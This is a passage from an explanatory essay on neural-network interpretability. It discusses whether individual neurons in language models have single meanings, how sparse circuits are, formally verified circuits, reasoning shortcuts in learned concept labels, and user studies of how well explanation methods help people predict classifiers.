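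In October, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that he and others had misread the evidence. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate halves, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 percent of these halves have one main function. Another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The best-known mixed neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks it responds to a V shape that both have, which would mean the neuron has a single meaning that the names "cat" and "car" described badly.

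But a name can also be stretched until it fits. Another of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He treats this as ordinary growth, in which a neuron with one job takes on related ones. That view is useful for finding one's way around a network, but anyone who infers from this neuron's firing that the text contains "iy" will sometimes be wrong. The 90 percent figure therefore measures something looser than a match between neurons and names. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how weak an activation one ignores and on what counts as one thing.

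The essay also met with scepticism. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how top models work inside. Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily contradict the 90 percent, because someone could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons work together.

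Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, test names more strictly. AI agents experimented on neurons of a newer Qwen model and wrote a short description of each. A second model read the description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the comparison passages were random text, which is a fairly easy test because random text is rarely close to the neuron's subject. High accuracy can also be misleading for a neuron that seldom fires. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 100, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time whether or not the neuron fires, only about 16 percent of the passages the judge picks will activate the neuron.

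The descriptions fit strong activations best. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were among the highest or lowest 3 percent. In the strong range, simulating a neuron from its description alone repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching it off. A formal explanation could restrict its condition to activations above a high threshold, where the description is most reliable, but the proof would then cover fewer inputs.

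In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix two subjects if judged only by its inputs, but its output has one simple meaning. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

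This finding is weaker than showing that 99 percent of neurons have a single meaning, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one text and a different one in the next. It also relies on the J-lens, a method for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, write that noisy text positions can corrupt the averages used to compute the lens, and they present an improved version.

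A description of the neuron's effect on the output, such as "adds John", also can't be used in a guarantee, because the naming step requires a description of the inputs that activate the neuron. That description, "text about password cracking or the Gospels", is much less natural.

Even if every neuron had a good name, an explanation might involve too many neurons for a person to read. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neurons they studied at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models and counted the neurons that had to stay on for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent while the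 number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is too many names to read for one token, although a particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons than the model's predictions as a whole.

### Changing a component and watching the output

If a neuron's name describes something the network uses, changing the neuron should change the output in the way we would expect from the name. In the example network at (1,1,0), the first unit outputs 1, the second outputs 0, and the score is 0.5. Switching off the first unit lowers the score to −0.5, and the network rejects the input. At (1,1,1), the same change lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5, and the network still accepts the input because the second unit is enough. The first unit adds 1 to the score in both cases, but looking only at the class would suggest that it did nothing at (1,1,1).

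Language models have similar backups. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

A small group of neurons can be enough to control a narrower behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons can control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate step from city to state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. Anyone who names such a set after a state is therefore making a risky prediction, that strengthening those neurons when the city is in a different state should produce the named state's capital.

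In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with purpose-built tools. They chose the neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering the model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods. Safety researchers can use both results, but a guarantee about inputs depends on detection, where the neurons compared less well with trained tools.

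### Circuits with a proof

These experiments test a component on a limited number of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to extend such a test to infinitely many. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal units that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour. To test one, they hold all the other units at preset values, such as zero or their average, and check whether the output stays about the same. With C as the circuit and f_C as the network with everything outside C held in this way, the proof has to show that

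$$\forall x \in D:\; \lVert f_C(x) - f(x) \rVert \leq \delta$$

where δ is the largest difference in scores that the user will tolerate.

In the example network, suppose the domain is all inputs within a radius of 0.1 of (1,1,0), and the circuit is the first unit, with the second held at 0. The circuit's score differs from the full network's by the second unit's true output, which lies between 0 and 0.1 on this domain, so the circuit passes with a tolerance of 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.05, it fails because the scores differ by 0.1 at (1,1,0.1), but a check at (1,1,0) alone would miss this because the scores are equal there.

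To prove the statement, Hadad and colleagues give the verifier two copies of the network that share one input, one complete and one with only the circuit active. The verifier then bounds the difference between their outputs. A second kind of guarantee addresses the arbitrary choice of preset values. It requires the circuit's output at each chosen reference input to stay within the tolerance for every combination of values that the other units could take somewhere in the domain.

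They ran deletion on internal components instead of input features, once with a sampled test and once with the verifier. The components were neurons for the handwritten digits and, for the other three datasets, convolutional filters, each of which applies the same small pattern detector across an image.

| Dataset | Sampled test: components kept | Circuits that hold on the whole domain | Verifier: components kept | Seconds |
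|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

All the circuits found with the verifier hold on the whole domain, because the program removes a component only after a proof. They are only 2 to 26 percent larger than the circuits found by sampling. Finding them takes a lot of time, though, even on these small networks of the kind used in verification competitions. The sampled search took less than a third of a second on average.

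A proved circuit can still mislead readers about how the network works. Hadad and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a network that takes two bits, x1 and x2, and combines the outputs of six units by exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The units compute x2, x1, x1, x1 ⊕ x2, x1 ⊕ x2 and 0, so the network's output always equals x2. The first unit alone is a circuit that matches the network on every input. The second and fourth units together form another, because x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2, and neither of them can be dropped. Someone who sees only the first circuit will think that the network copies x2, while someone who sees only the second circuit will think that it compares the two bits and then cancels x1. Both mechanisms are present, and neither proof gives a reason to prefer one description over the other.

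The same network shows that deletion can stop too early. The first three units also form a faithful circuit. Removing any one of them breaks it, but removing the second and third together leaves the first, which is faithful on its own. Hadad and colleagues prove that deletion finds a minimal circuit if the circuit must meet both guarantees at once and two other conditions hold. First, the values tried for the units outside the circuit must come from a domain at least as large as the input domain. Second, any mixture of activations from different inputs in that domain must itself be possible. The example network meets the second condition over the whole feature space, since with x1 = 1 its units output x2 and x3, which can take any values. A deep network will rarely meet it exactly, because later units depend on earlier ones.

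None of these proofs establishes what a component means. In the paper's picture of a circuit for CIFAR-10, the filters are labeled only by number. The verifier proved that those filters reproduce the network's scores, and the proof would be the same whether filter 7 detected wheels, fur or nothing that people have a word for.

### Concept labels that training can swap

A network can also learn the wrong meaning for a concept and still get every answer right. Suppose a network labels photos as "cat" or "bird", and a fixed rule adds up the cats in each pair of photos. The training data contain only the totals. If every pair has one cat and one bird, the total is always 1. A network that calls every cat a bird and every bird a cat also gets 1, so the totals cannot show which labelling is right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. A proof that one active "cat" neuron in a pair guarantees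 a total of 1 would be valid for both networks. Adding pairs of two birds, with a total of 0, to the training data rules out the swap.

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, studied which labelling a network learns. In abductive learning, the network predicts the concept labels, a logical rule revises the predictions to fit the known outcome, and the network trains on the revised labels for the next round.

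This loop can amplify errors. Suppose the network gives the bird in a mixed pair a 60 percent chance of being a cat and the cat a 40 percent chance. The correct labelling then has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the swapped one has 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The rule discards the other two labellings because they don't contain exactly one cat. The swapped labelling makes up 0.36 of the remaining 0.52, or 69 percent, so in the next round the network learns to call the bird a cat with 69 percent confidence instead of 60.

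Gao and Jiang prove that such an error can become permanent. If any two of the labellings that fit the outcomes differ in at least two labels, and the total probability of those labellings is above one half (here it is 0.52), further training never changes another label. The proof assumes that the network's image features are fixed, that each update uses the whole dataset, and that the steps are not too large.

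The experiments used photos of cats and birds from CIFAR-10. In one, the training set had 24 photos in six groups of four, and the network received only the number of cats in each group. These numbers were consistent with 9,216 different labellings. All 96 training runs found one of these labellings, but 93 runs mislabelled at least one photo. Runs that started from the same network and differed only in how the training procedure weighted its updates disagreed on a median of 10 of the 24 labels.

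The problem was milder but still present in ordinary training. Gao and Jiang used 1,024 photos to compare two standard training algorithms, SGD and Adam, from the same starting networks. In the 28 cases where both matched all the counts, they disagreed on a median of 90 labels. Each additional percentage point of mislabelled training photos was associated with a drop of about one percentage point in accuracy on new photos.

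Training can even go wrong when only the correct labels fit. In another experiment, each of 256 photos was paired once with a photo of the same kind and eight times with a photo of the other kind. When the mixed pairs carried 90 percent of the weight in training, all 96 runs learned the right labels. At 98 percent, 25 runs swapped every label. Checking the totals for the same-kind pairs would reveal this failure, because they were all wrong. In the earlier experiments every total was right, and only photos with known labels could have revealed the errors. Concept bottleneck models trained on labelled concepts therefore have an advantage over systems that learn their concepts from outcomes alone.

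### Whether people can predict the network

A name can be accurate and still be useless to its reader. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured usefulness by whether people could predict a classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 people online and tested six attribution methods, which produce maps of the pixels that matter most to a decision. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images with no explanations shown. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation with the first five images, except for one group that saw none. Another group saw maps unrelated to the classifier.

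The results depended on the task:

- One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. After the last session, people without explanations predicted 62.9 percent of its answers, while people who had seen maps from a method called Grad-CAM predicted 84.1 percent.
- For two families of leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart, the figures were 78.6 percent without explanations and 86.3 percent with the SmoothGrad method.
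- For two species of fox that the classifier often confused, no method helped significantly.

Colin and colleagues attribute the failure on foxes to the maps showing where to look but not what to look for. A map that highlights both foxes' ears doesn't show whether the ears' length, shape or colour matters. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A sufficient reason made of pixels has the same limitation.

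They also compared usefulness with faithfulness, which they measured by how much the classifier's score falls as the most important pixels are removed. The relationship was weak and perhaps negative. This does not show that proved explanations are unhelpful, because a proof of sufficiency is a different and much stricter standard than this measure. But it undermines the assumption that a more accurate explanation will automatically be more useful.

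*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for the difference. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an explanation succeeds if the reader's idea of the system stays consistent with further observations. They regard correctness as helpful but not strictly necessary, a standard that would suit a conversation better than an audit. They also argue that readers tend to fill in whatever an explanation leaves out, sometimes wrongly. Suppose an applicant to the example network learns that x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 were enough for acceptance, and assumes that x2 must be high for everyone. The network accepts (1,0,1), so seeing that case would correct the mistake. Jacovi and colleagues therefore recommend letting readers explore contrasting cases.

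In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) distinguish three ways prototypes can fail to explain a decision. People may not recognise what a prototype shows, they may see no resemblance between it and the matching part of the new image, or they may not follow how the matches lead to the decision. The study tested six prototype networks and one method that extracts concepts from images without labels, using photos of birds, cars, cats, dogs and dogs' wild relatives. The rectangles usually used to show a prototype can include part of the animal when the prototype actually responds to the background, so the researchers outlined only the area where the response exceeded 70 percent.

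In the first experiment, online participants saw prototypes from two methods and chose the better one. Each person judged ten pairs, including two with known answers to catch careless responses. Participants were asked to imagine someone pointing to the outlined part and saying that the image shows a bird because of it, and to consider how much they would agree. This measured which prototypes people find convincing, whereas the experiment with huskies and wolves measured whether people had learned how the classifier behaves. A participant thinking of a wing's shape could agree that the wing is a good reason to call something a bird, even if the prototype responds to the wing's colour.
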